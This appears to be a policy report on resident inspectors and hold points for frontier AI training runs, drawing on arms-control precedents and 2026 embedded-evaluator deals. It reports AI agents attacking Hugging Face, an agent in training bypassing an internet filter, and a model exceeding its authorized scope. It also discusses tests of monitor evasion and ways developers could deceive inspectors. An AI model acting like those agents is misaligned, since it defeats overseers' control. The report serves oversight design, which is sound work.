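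If the Soviets said that a large vehicle contained no such missile, they had to demonstrate it. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors monitored everything that left, at first with a measuring tape and a fixed rod for large cargo.

Watching a gate was tedious and needed many people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes early shifts of four people, all working in pairs. A nurse who served there from 1991 recalled 12-hour shifts and 30 people living on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave the compound, and the Soviets often refused.

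The protocol required inspectors not to interfere with the plant's activities and to keep delays to departing vehicles short. Visiting teams had more power. During a short-notice inspection, no vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile or related equipment could leave until the team had inspected it. This hold was brief because the visit could last no more than 24 hours, or 32 if the escort agreed. The team could only check what the vehicle was carrying and had no say over whether the journey was wise.

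Other inspectors watched crews destroy banned missiles. If a crew departed from the agreed procedure, the inspectors could point this out to their escort, but the protocol gave them no power to stop the work themselves.

### The X-ray dispute of 1990

The American team at Votkinsk planned to use CargoScan, an X-ray system that could measure a missile's second stage through its canister. A memorandum signed in December 1989 set procedures for it. Technicians installed the last equipment in January 1990, and US experts declared the system ready, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet officials then raised objections about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, who would operate the system and whether the X-rays were safe.

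On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to put the railcar in a building in the American compound, where US inspectors kept it under constant watch while the two governments discussed the problem.

The railcar stayed there until the evening of 9 March, when Soviet officials announced that they were taking it out. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Later that day, according to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors examined two more missile railcars by hand, but the railcars left without being X-rayed, despite American objections.

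By then, US Secretary of State James Baker had protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this was believed to be the highest-level complaint about the treaty yet, and that there was concern in the US administration that critics would use the dispute to attack new arms treaties. The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk for five days and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do. By the end of March the system was scanning railcars.

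The railcar had waited for more than a week because both governments agreed to hold it. Once the Soviets changed their minds, the inspectors could record what happened and complain, but they couldn't stop the railcar from leaving. An AI hold that depended on the developer continuing to cooperate would have the same weakness.

The negotiators had at least provided a second way to check the first missile. The Americans could look inside the canister if they had no X-ray. For a training run, the developer and the body could agree on a substitute test in case the main one failed. They would also need to decide, before the first hold point, who could declare the testing equipment ready. The Americans and Soviets had left this open to dispute, and it took a diplomatic mission to settle it.

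Gate monitoring is less useful for AI than for missiles, because someone can copy a model's weights over a network, while a missile weighing tens of tonnes has to leave by road or rail. An inspector at a data centre would have to monitor network connections and computing activity as well as the people and equipment entering and leaving.

### Watching the destruction of chemical weapons

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the destruction of chemical weapons from inside the plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed them to be present throughout the active phase of destruction and gave them unimpeded access to every part of the site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV* contains rules for the whole process, from the arrival of the weapons to the mutilation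 of the leftover metal parts.

A state had to notify the inspection team leader in writing at least four hours before each shipment left storage for the destruction plant. The inspectors had to verify the contents before destruction began, because nobody could count the shells afterward.

That step closely resembles a hold point. But unlike the American nuclear regulation, the rules did not require anyone's consent before work could proceed. Nor did they specify what the inspectors could do if the plant destroyed a batch before they had checked it. The inspectors could presumably record the gap and report it to the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff. After each period, the Secretariat had to confirm the state's declaration of how much it had destroyed, and an unverified batch would have made that difficult. A state that wanted credit for meeting its deadlines therefore had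 good reason to wait for the inspectors' check.

A state destroying chemical weapons needs someone to confirm that it has done so, while an AI developer mainly wants to continue training. The developer could continue without an inspector's confirmation and lose little, unless the training run legally depended on it.

Under the convention, the Secretariat and member states settled many difficult questions well before destruction began. The Secretariat had to give the state a draft inspection plan at least 270 days before the start of destruction and visit the plant at least 240 days before. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states, was supposed to finish reviewing the agreed plan at least 180 days before. If any member objected, the Council consulted the state and could refer the matter to the conference of all member states.

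Inspectors arrived at least 60 days before destruction began to oversee the installation of monitoring equipment and test it. Plants that were already destroying weapons had to stop for this, but for no more than 60 days. The treaty required the stop, so no inspector had to order it, and the time limit kept plants from waiting indefinitely.

The convention also let inspectors use the plant's own instruments if they first inspected them and saw them tested, according to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the rules. AI inspectors could use a developer's training logs and test systems on similar terms. This would be cheaper than building a duplicate set, but inspectors would still need to check that nobody had changed the systems since the last test.

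By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. Inspectors could do their job without the power to stop a plant, but they were monitoring work that each state had already promised to finish.

### Is there a precedent for international release?

None of the resident teams described here had the power to release work for the next stage:

| Case | Who stationed the inspectors? | Whose consent did this require? | Could they stop work? | Could they release it? |
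|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rokkasho | IAEA | Japan | No | No; Japan's regulator decides whether the plant may operate |
| Iran under the 2015 deal | IAEA | Iran | No | No |
| Zaporizhzhia | IAEA | Ukraine, with access allowed by Russia | No | No |
| Votkinsk and Magna | The United States and the Soviet Union, at each other's plants | The other country, by treaty | No, apart from short delays to inspect vehicles | No |
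| Chemical weapons destruction plants | OPCW | The state destroying the weapons | The convention's destruction rules gave them no such power | The same rules gave them no such power; the Secretariat confirmed destruction afterwards |

There is some precedent for release by an international body rather than a resident inspector. One example is the IAEA's old rule on shipments. More recently, in July 2022, Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the United Nations agreed to let ships carry grain from Ukrainian ports during the war. They set up a centre in Istanbul, where joint teams inspected ships for unauthorised cargo and people, and the ships could continue once the centre had cleared them.

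Staff at the Black Sea Grain Initiative's Joint Coordination Centre routinely released ships held for inspection, and they had to work quickly because ships queued when inspections slowed. Inspections also needed Russian participation, and the arrangement ended when Russia withdrew in July 2023. An AI inspection body could have the same problem if every release needed the agreement of inspectors from rival states, since any of those states might want the developer to fall behind.

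## What access do outside evaluators have inside AI companies?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises and examine unreleased models. None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run, extend a hold or release one. Like the international inspectors at Rokkasho or Votkinsk, the evaluators are there by consent, but their consent comes from a company, which also chooses the evaluators and sets many of the terms.

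Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company by agreement and have no legal power over it. But an international body can learn from their agreements how much access developers will give when no law requires it.

### Testing from a distance

Outsiders have mostly tested models remotely, shortly before launch. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, tested Claude Opus 5.5 this way before its September 2026 launch. Its staff had ten business days of access through an API, a connection that lets outside software use a model without revealing how it works inside. They gave the model five tasks, mainly to judge whether it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR did not check whether Anthropic had followed its safety policies, and Anthropic could edit the summary of the evaluation before METR signed off on it (METR,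 2026).

Evaluators have sometimes seen unfinished models too. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that outside evaluators had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as versions close to launch. A developer can therefore already share checkpoints with outsiders, as a hold point would require. But training does not have to wait for their results, so the practice is closer to a witness point.

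In early 2026 METR looked at how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers), according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR reported that they found new weaknesses at both companies.

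METR has publicly disagreed with a company's risk assessment. On 8 May it published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which assessed the danger of AI automating research. METR (2026) concluded that this part of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. A review like this can embarrass a company into doing better work next time, but it comes too late to inform a decision due within 12 hours.

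### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Infobae reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies as a first step towards moderating the pace of development. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that the company would do the same. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. His promise followed news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July.

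Employee-like access would be a large change. An evaluator with an API can learn only how a model responds, while an employee can also read internal messages, ask a colleague why a test gave a strange result, and look at a related project that nobody thought to mention.

### What METR can see at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Otherwise, Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model will act against its developers'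 intentions. The rest of METR's staff are not involved in this work.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. These terms took some negotiation, and days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

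Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

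SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic has compared the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR may have similar access, but it has only its agreement to rely on, whereas bank examiners work for an agency with legal powers over the bank.

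In the hypothetical Saturday scenario, METR's team could probably read the record of the disputed third trial and question the engineers who ran the test. If the evaluators thought the model had failed, they could tell Anthropic's managers that night and publish their view later. Anthropic could still resume training at 14:00 or earlier.

### How much the public gets to see

An assessment METR published on 5 November shows how much redaction can limit a report. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They interviewed people and saw test results for internal models and detailed figures on training, including how Anthropic divided its computing power.

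METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is serious, because publishing a better training method would spread the capabilities that worry evaluators. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

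For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, rather than only the narrow categories it described in October. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR's later reports will be a better test of the new terms.

An international body's inspectors could send the full evidence to its central board and publish a shorter version with the trade secrets removed. The board would then not have to rely on conclusions alone when deciding whether to release a hold point, although governments on the board might want those secrets for their own companies.

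### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behavior), Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms of the assessments, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, gives Transluce's own terms in detail.

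| Evaluator | What it examines | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
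| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inside of the model | Researchers working at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

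Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A body deciding whether to release a run would want to know whether all four are true. Apollo has four months to test them, so most of the testing would have to happen before a run reached its hold point.

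Apollo's agreement also limits what it can publish from conversations. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo may publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and rumors, but it could keep an important fact out of a report. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

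METR's agreement with OpenAI gives METR the role closest to that of an inspector at a hold point, because it can sample checkpoints from one very large training run and decide for itself what to look for. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behavior METR had proposed. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second study, in which METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring systems, but they have not settled its scope.

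Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. Its researchers might therefore notice a problem in time to pause a run, but they would be advising the OpenAI researchers who conduct the training.

Transluce can request more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. The two organizations intend to run a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks.

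On the Saturday, the ban on publishing anything about internal-only models would stop Transluce from telling the public what it had found in the disputed trial, because a half-trained model is almost by definition internal.

Transluce could, however, raise a concern with OpenAI's executives or with the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a model's launch over safety concerns. Going to the committee is probably the closest any of these evaluators can come to stopping something, but the committee would make the decision, and delaying a launch does not stop training.

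### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access under its own agreement is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Critics think the same is true of the other evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

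Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September wording an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. According to Boise State Public Radio, the company also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that, depending on what each assessment needed, evaluators would receive model checkpoints, source code and training data and talk with the engineers responsible.

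OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it does not show that the company has kept Altman's promise. Evaluators limited to pre-approved colleagues and a fixed topic, with no access to ordinary messages, do not have the working conditions of an employee. Still, outsiders have rarely had this much access to a developer's unfinished work, and a company has reason to worry about who holds its secrets. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, although METR believes they got no sensitive information.

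How much limited access matters for a hold point depends on the inspector's task. An inspector needs the files and some computing power to confirm that a test used the right checkpoint or to run it again. Finding out whether anyone has concealed a failure is much harder without access to Slack and free conversation with staff. The engineer who knows what happened may not be on the approved list. American nuclear inspectors avoid this problem because they have a legal right to the same access as employees.

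### Who stops and restarts training now

At present, developers decide whether to pause their own training, and in 2026 some did. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause, following the Hugging Face attack, in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

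OpenAI stopped training again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as programs the model can operate. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

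Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, the same kind of failure as in the invented Saturday test. By late November it had launched a successor, Astra 6.2, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*.

These episodes show that a developer can halt a frontier run quickly, keep it on hold for weeks and start it again. They also weaken the argument that any pause would be ruinous. OpenAI's engineers, who knew the system well, stopped the September run without first having to explain the problem to an outside official.

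But OpenAI also judged whether its own repairs were good enough. It exercised all four powers described earlier (observing, stopping, extending and releasing), and no outsider had to agree at any stage. Its condition for resuming in September was its own confidence. A competitor's progress or an impatient investor could influence that judgment even if everyone in the company acted honestly.

OpenAI has also proposed that a safety case (a structured argument for safety) should come before it continues frontier reinforcement learning. This would be somewhat like a hold point, because training would wait for a document that someone could check. If OpenAI both writes and accepts the case, this resembles the American nuclear rule under which a company's own representative gives consent. The new evaluators may make that internal check stricter, since OpenAI describes their work as complementing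 its safety cases and Transluce will be able to read some of the documents. An international body could go further by requiring its own approval of the same documents.

### What the law adds

President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

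An auditor of this kind checks whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, but does not decide whether a particular model should continue training. The accord is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model. The Commission can use this power to check whether the developer complies with the law, if the information the developer has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk confirmed by an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a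 fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

These powers mainly concern models already on the EU market, and the Act generally excludes research and development before that point. The Commission might be able to demand changes to the further training of a model already on sale, since more training could be part of reducing a risk. But neither article establishes a hold point or gives the Commission the power to release a run. An evaluation that begins with a formal request is also unlikely to finish overnight.

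American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and to report serious incidents, but it does not require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to ask the state's permission before continuing a training run.

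An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have regulated training more closely, by requiring annual independent audits and requiring developers to be able to shut down a model, including its training, before they began training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Even under that bill, annual auditors would usually have missed the stage of a training run at which a decision was needed.

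A court could also, in principle, halt a training run, because a judge can sometimes order a company to stop an activity while a case continues. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. But to halt a run, someone would first have to persuade a judge that the danger justified an order, and the developer may be the only one with the evidence.

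Amodei published a second essay on the subject in early December, listing five things he thinks AI legislation should include, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI currently have no regulator they could ask to keep a training run on hold.

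## Does a decision within hours need an inspector on site?

Most of the work in a 12-hour hold would go no faster with an inspector in the building. The tests can run only as fast as the machines allow, and analysts elsewhere can read the results just as quickly if the developer sends them. An inspector on site is more useful for checking that the evaluators tested the right model, reading material too sensitive to send, and asking staff unplanned questions. Even then, much of the benefit comes from the weeks the inspector spent there before the hold.

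### The Saturday hold, hour by hour

In the invented case, training stops at 02:00, the test results are in by 04:00, and a decision is due by 14:00. The timetable below adds the remaining times, also invented, for the case where the inspector asks for the larger test of 2,000 trials.

| Time | Step | What sets the pace | Does being there save time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00–02:10 | Secure the checkpoint | The machines computing its hash | Hardly |
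| 02:00–04:00 | Run the agreed tests | The testing machines | No |
| 04:00–05:00 | Read the results | The number of readers | Only if the records can't leave the building |
| 05:00–07:00 | Question staff | Finding and waking the right engineers | Probably |
| 07:00–12:00 | Run the larger test | Moving it to the idle chips, then the chips themselves | Hardly |
| 12:00–13:50 | Decide | Reaching whoever has the authority | Only if that person is the inspector |
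| 13:50–14:00 | Transmit the decision | Checking that the message is genuine | No |

Securing the checkpoint means recording its hash and confirming that no copy is still training. If the checkpoint takes up 28 terabytes, one processor reading a gigabyte a second would need almost eight hours to hash it, while a hundred processors hashing separate pieces would need about five minutes. The inspector's location doesn't affect the hashing time, but someone has to set up the hundred processors beforehand.

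A remote desk, where analysts at the body's headquarters review evidence around the clock, could read the results faster than a resident. The evaluators flagged three of the 200 trials, but someone should also read the other 197, because one more clear violation would put the model over the limit. At two minutes a trial, an inspector working alone would need 6 hours and 40 minutes to read all 200 and would finish at 10:40. Ten analysts splitting the trials would need 40 minutes.

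A resident is most likely to save time when questioning staff. Someone who has worked near the team for months probably knows who wrote the disputed test. But at 05:00 on a Saturday that engineer is likely to be asleep at home, so the inspector has to phone, just as an analyst abroad would. Knowing whom to call might save an hour, but being in the building would save little more.

Moving the larger test then takes three hours, and finishing it takes two more if the idle chips run it ten times faster. The inspector can watch the engineers move it but can't do much to hurry them.

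The body can send its decision from anywhere as a digitally signed message. Some proposals would build this into the hardware, with chips that slow down unless they receive periodic confirmation that their owner is following the rules. To guard against abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve such enforcement. Each party could sign from its own office. Baker and colleagues also doubt that the security features in current AI chips are robust enough to rely on.

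### What has to be ready before 02:00

Outside evaluations usually take far longer than 12 hours. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and Apollo Research has four months at OpenAI. Evaluators who already had accounts, tools and an agreement could work faster, but they probably could not do even METR's ten days of work in one night.

The hold therefore leaves time only for short tests whose method everyone has already agreed on. Before the hold begins, the body needs the developer's safety case and evidence that the tests bring out the behavior they target and that the monitoring systems would detect it. It should also have interviewed the main staff by then.

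The body can also work out in advance how large a test has to be. For a failure rate measured to within a given margin, with 95 percent confidence, the approximate formula is:

Trials needed = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / margin²

For a rate of 1 percent and a margin of half a percentage point, this gives about 1,500 trials. The testing machines in the Saturday case can run 100 an hour, so the test would take 15 hours, longer than the hold. A statistician could have pointed this out weeks earlier, and the body could have asked the developer to set aside more machines.

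Preparation has a limit, however, because the earlier evidence comes from earlier checkpoints, and the body presumably put the hold point where it expected the model to change. The overnight tests should therefore also cover signs that the older evidence is out of date, such as a sudden improvement at hacking. If there are such signs, the evaluators may need weeks, even with an inspector on site.

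This makes a resident more useful before the hold than during it. A resident who has followed the run for a month may know that the evaluators also disagreed about ambiguous file access at the previous checkpoint, and could have asked them to agree on a rule before the hold. A remote analyst could learn of the disagreement only if it appeared in the records.

### Which site?

A nuclear plant has one or a few control rooms and reactor buildings, all close together. An AI developer's chips may be in one region, its researchers in a city a thousand kilometres away, and its logs on a cloud company's servers somewhere else.

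*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates inspections of data centres from inspections of developers. At a data centre, inspectors could compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, look for tampering and read activity logs, if the chips keep them. At a developer's offices, they could review code, check that staff had carried out evaluations properly and interview key people about safety and security. Most of what the inspector needs on that Saturday is at the offices.

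The data centre matters mainly for confirming that training has stopped, which is harder if one run uses several sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers could combine even sites with around 5,000 chips each for a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites.

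Suppose the 100,000 chips in the Saturday case are split equally among four data centres, and one centre secretly continues training from a copy of the checkpoint. In 12 hours it could do about as much training as all four would do together in three hours. An inspector at any of the other three centres would see only idle machines.

To catch this, the body would have to watch all four sites at once. It could use power meters and network taps that sample the data passing between chips. Baker and colleagues think both could be fitted to existing hardware, though the most thorough taps would require redesigning some equipment around the chips. Researchers also still need a reliable way to analyse the readings. Until they have one, the body could send a technician to each data centre during the hold.

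Repairs could also bring inspectors to data centres. Harack and colleagues point out that replacing a faulty chip creates a chance to tamper with verified equipment unless an inspector oversees the work. They call for more research on the delays this would cause. Chips fail so often that overseeing repairs could take a lot of time, but it needs a hardware technician rather than someone who can judge a model.

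A resident inspector should therefore probably have a desk near the researchers, while instruments or technicians cover the data centres. The inspectors at Votkinsk, by contrast, watched the factory gate.

### What a person on site can add

A developer could cheat by testing a well-behaved copy of the model and then resuming training from the original. Comparing hashes would reveal the switch, unless the developer's own software computes the hashes and reports false ones.

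Harack and colleagues propose a technical way to run tests without anyone from the inspecting side having to see the model. While a data centre is working, its equipment publishes cryptographic commitments, short codes that can later be used to check the data but don't reveal it. The developer later brings the data to a neutral data centre, where machines confirm that it matches the commitments, run the tests and delete the data.

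The scheme isn't ready, however. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. The scheme also can't, by itself, verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet. That could affect the disputed Saturday test, which measures whether a model stays within its authorized limits, because a realistic version might well give the model internet access.

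In the meantime, a person on site can do some of the same work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. For example, the body could keep a few of its own chips in the developer's building, and an inspector would watch engineers copy the checkpoint onto them and run the test there. Copying 4 terabytes of weights over a 100-gigabit link would take a little over five minutes.

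Baker and colleagues think trusted chips for such tests could be on or off the developer's site. If the chips were on site, both sides would need to vet their design and inspect the hardware, which is harder for these chips than for simple sensors. Keeping them on site helps with secrecy as well as authenticity, because the weights never leave the developer's premises.

A test on these chips would not prove that the checkpoint came from the declared training run. Inspectors could rerun random segments of the training and compare the results, but Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake records of training that never took place. Detecting such fakes takes further tests, which evaluators would have to develop well before the hold.

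Some evidence, including training code and the text of a model's reasoning, is too sensitive to send abroad. A developer could reasonably refuse to send it to an office where officials from rival countries work, but still let one inspector read it in a locked room. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper proposes limiting trial inspections to the largest data centres and designing them to protect such secrets.

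An inspector can also ask questions that no one wrote down in advance, such as why the team reran one test on Thursday or who decided that the third case was ambiguous. An analyst can ask these by video, but has to know about the rerun first. Someone in the office is more likely to hear about it by chance.

Regular in-person contact also gives worried employees a way to reach the inspectors. Both Wasil and colleagues and Baker and colleagues recommend it because a determined employer could block or watch other channels. A violation is harder to conceal when many people are involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a developer might confine a violation to a small, trusted group, and as AI systems take over more engineering, fewer people may know enough to report one.

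Security rules could easily spoil this advantage. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected side stay with inspectors at all times, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar precautions for AI. An engineer is unlikely to mention a problem in front of the company's escort. The body could accept escorts in data centres, where an inspector might damage or copy something, but insist on private conversations in the offices.

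An inspector on site can also be deceived. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs and hidden code among the ways to evade inspectors. An inspector who has no independent record to compare with a doctored log is as easy to fool at the developer's desk as in another country.

### The case for reviewing from elsewhere

Officials can supervise a company closely without being based at its site. They can work from their own offices in a team that covers only that company, with wide and continuous access to its information.

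The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has stationed examiners permanently at large banks, while British bank supervisors have mostly worked from their own offices. The size of the team may matter more than its location. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

Nuclear inspectors have a stronger reason than AI inspectors to live near the site, because they need to look at pumps and pipes. Most of the evidence about an AI model is digital, as it is for a bank. On this view, AI inspectors might need to visit a developer only for work such as examining a model's internals, when giving outsiders a copy of the weights would be too dangerous.

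In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as the power to gather information that isn't public, combined with discretion over how to respond to it. Under his proposal, the law would forbid training above a set amount of computing power unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors might review internal documents, interview employees at any level, observe meetings, require changes to a model or delay its deployment. An official could do nearly all of this remotely, with access to the company's systems and a video link.

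His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, and where the aim is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials so much discretion. An international body could apply a similar test to resident inspectors, stationing them on site only for tasks that a remote team can't do.

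Banks are an imperfect comparison because they can send supervisors standard figures every day, and both sides broadly know what a worrying figure looks like. No one has an equivalent measure of how safe a model is. The most important record may be one nobody thought to include in the daily report, so chance discoveries on site are more valuable in AI than in banking.

Arms control offers some support for remote review. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties made between 1959 and 2015. Inspectors from international organisations used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. The paper proposes a similar arrangement for AI that relies mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit when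 something looked wrong or a state asked, and would make routine visits to the most important sites.

The comparison shows what negotiators agreed to, but not how well it worked. Many of those treaties also covered things that cameras, seals or seismic sensors can detect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, rather than whether a banned substance is present. Power readings could show that the run had stopped at 02:00, but not whether the third trial was a violation.

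*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but that visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Stationing an inspector permanently on site would reduce the gaps in monitoring, though one person still can't watch a cluster around the clock. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives inspectors tasks such as counting chips, checking them for tampering and auditing security. Visiting teams could do all of these between hold points.

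### Four ways to arrange it

The body could keep inspectors at the developer permanently, send them for the weeks around each hold point, have them on call nearby, or rely entirely on staff working remotely.

| Arrangement | Speed during a hold | Evidence available | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residence | Immediate, with little to learn at the start | Sensitive records, staff and ordinary working days | A few outsiders have deep access for a long time |
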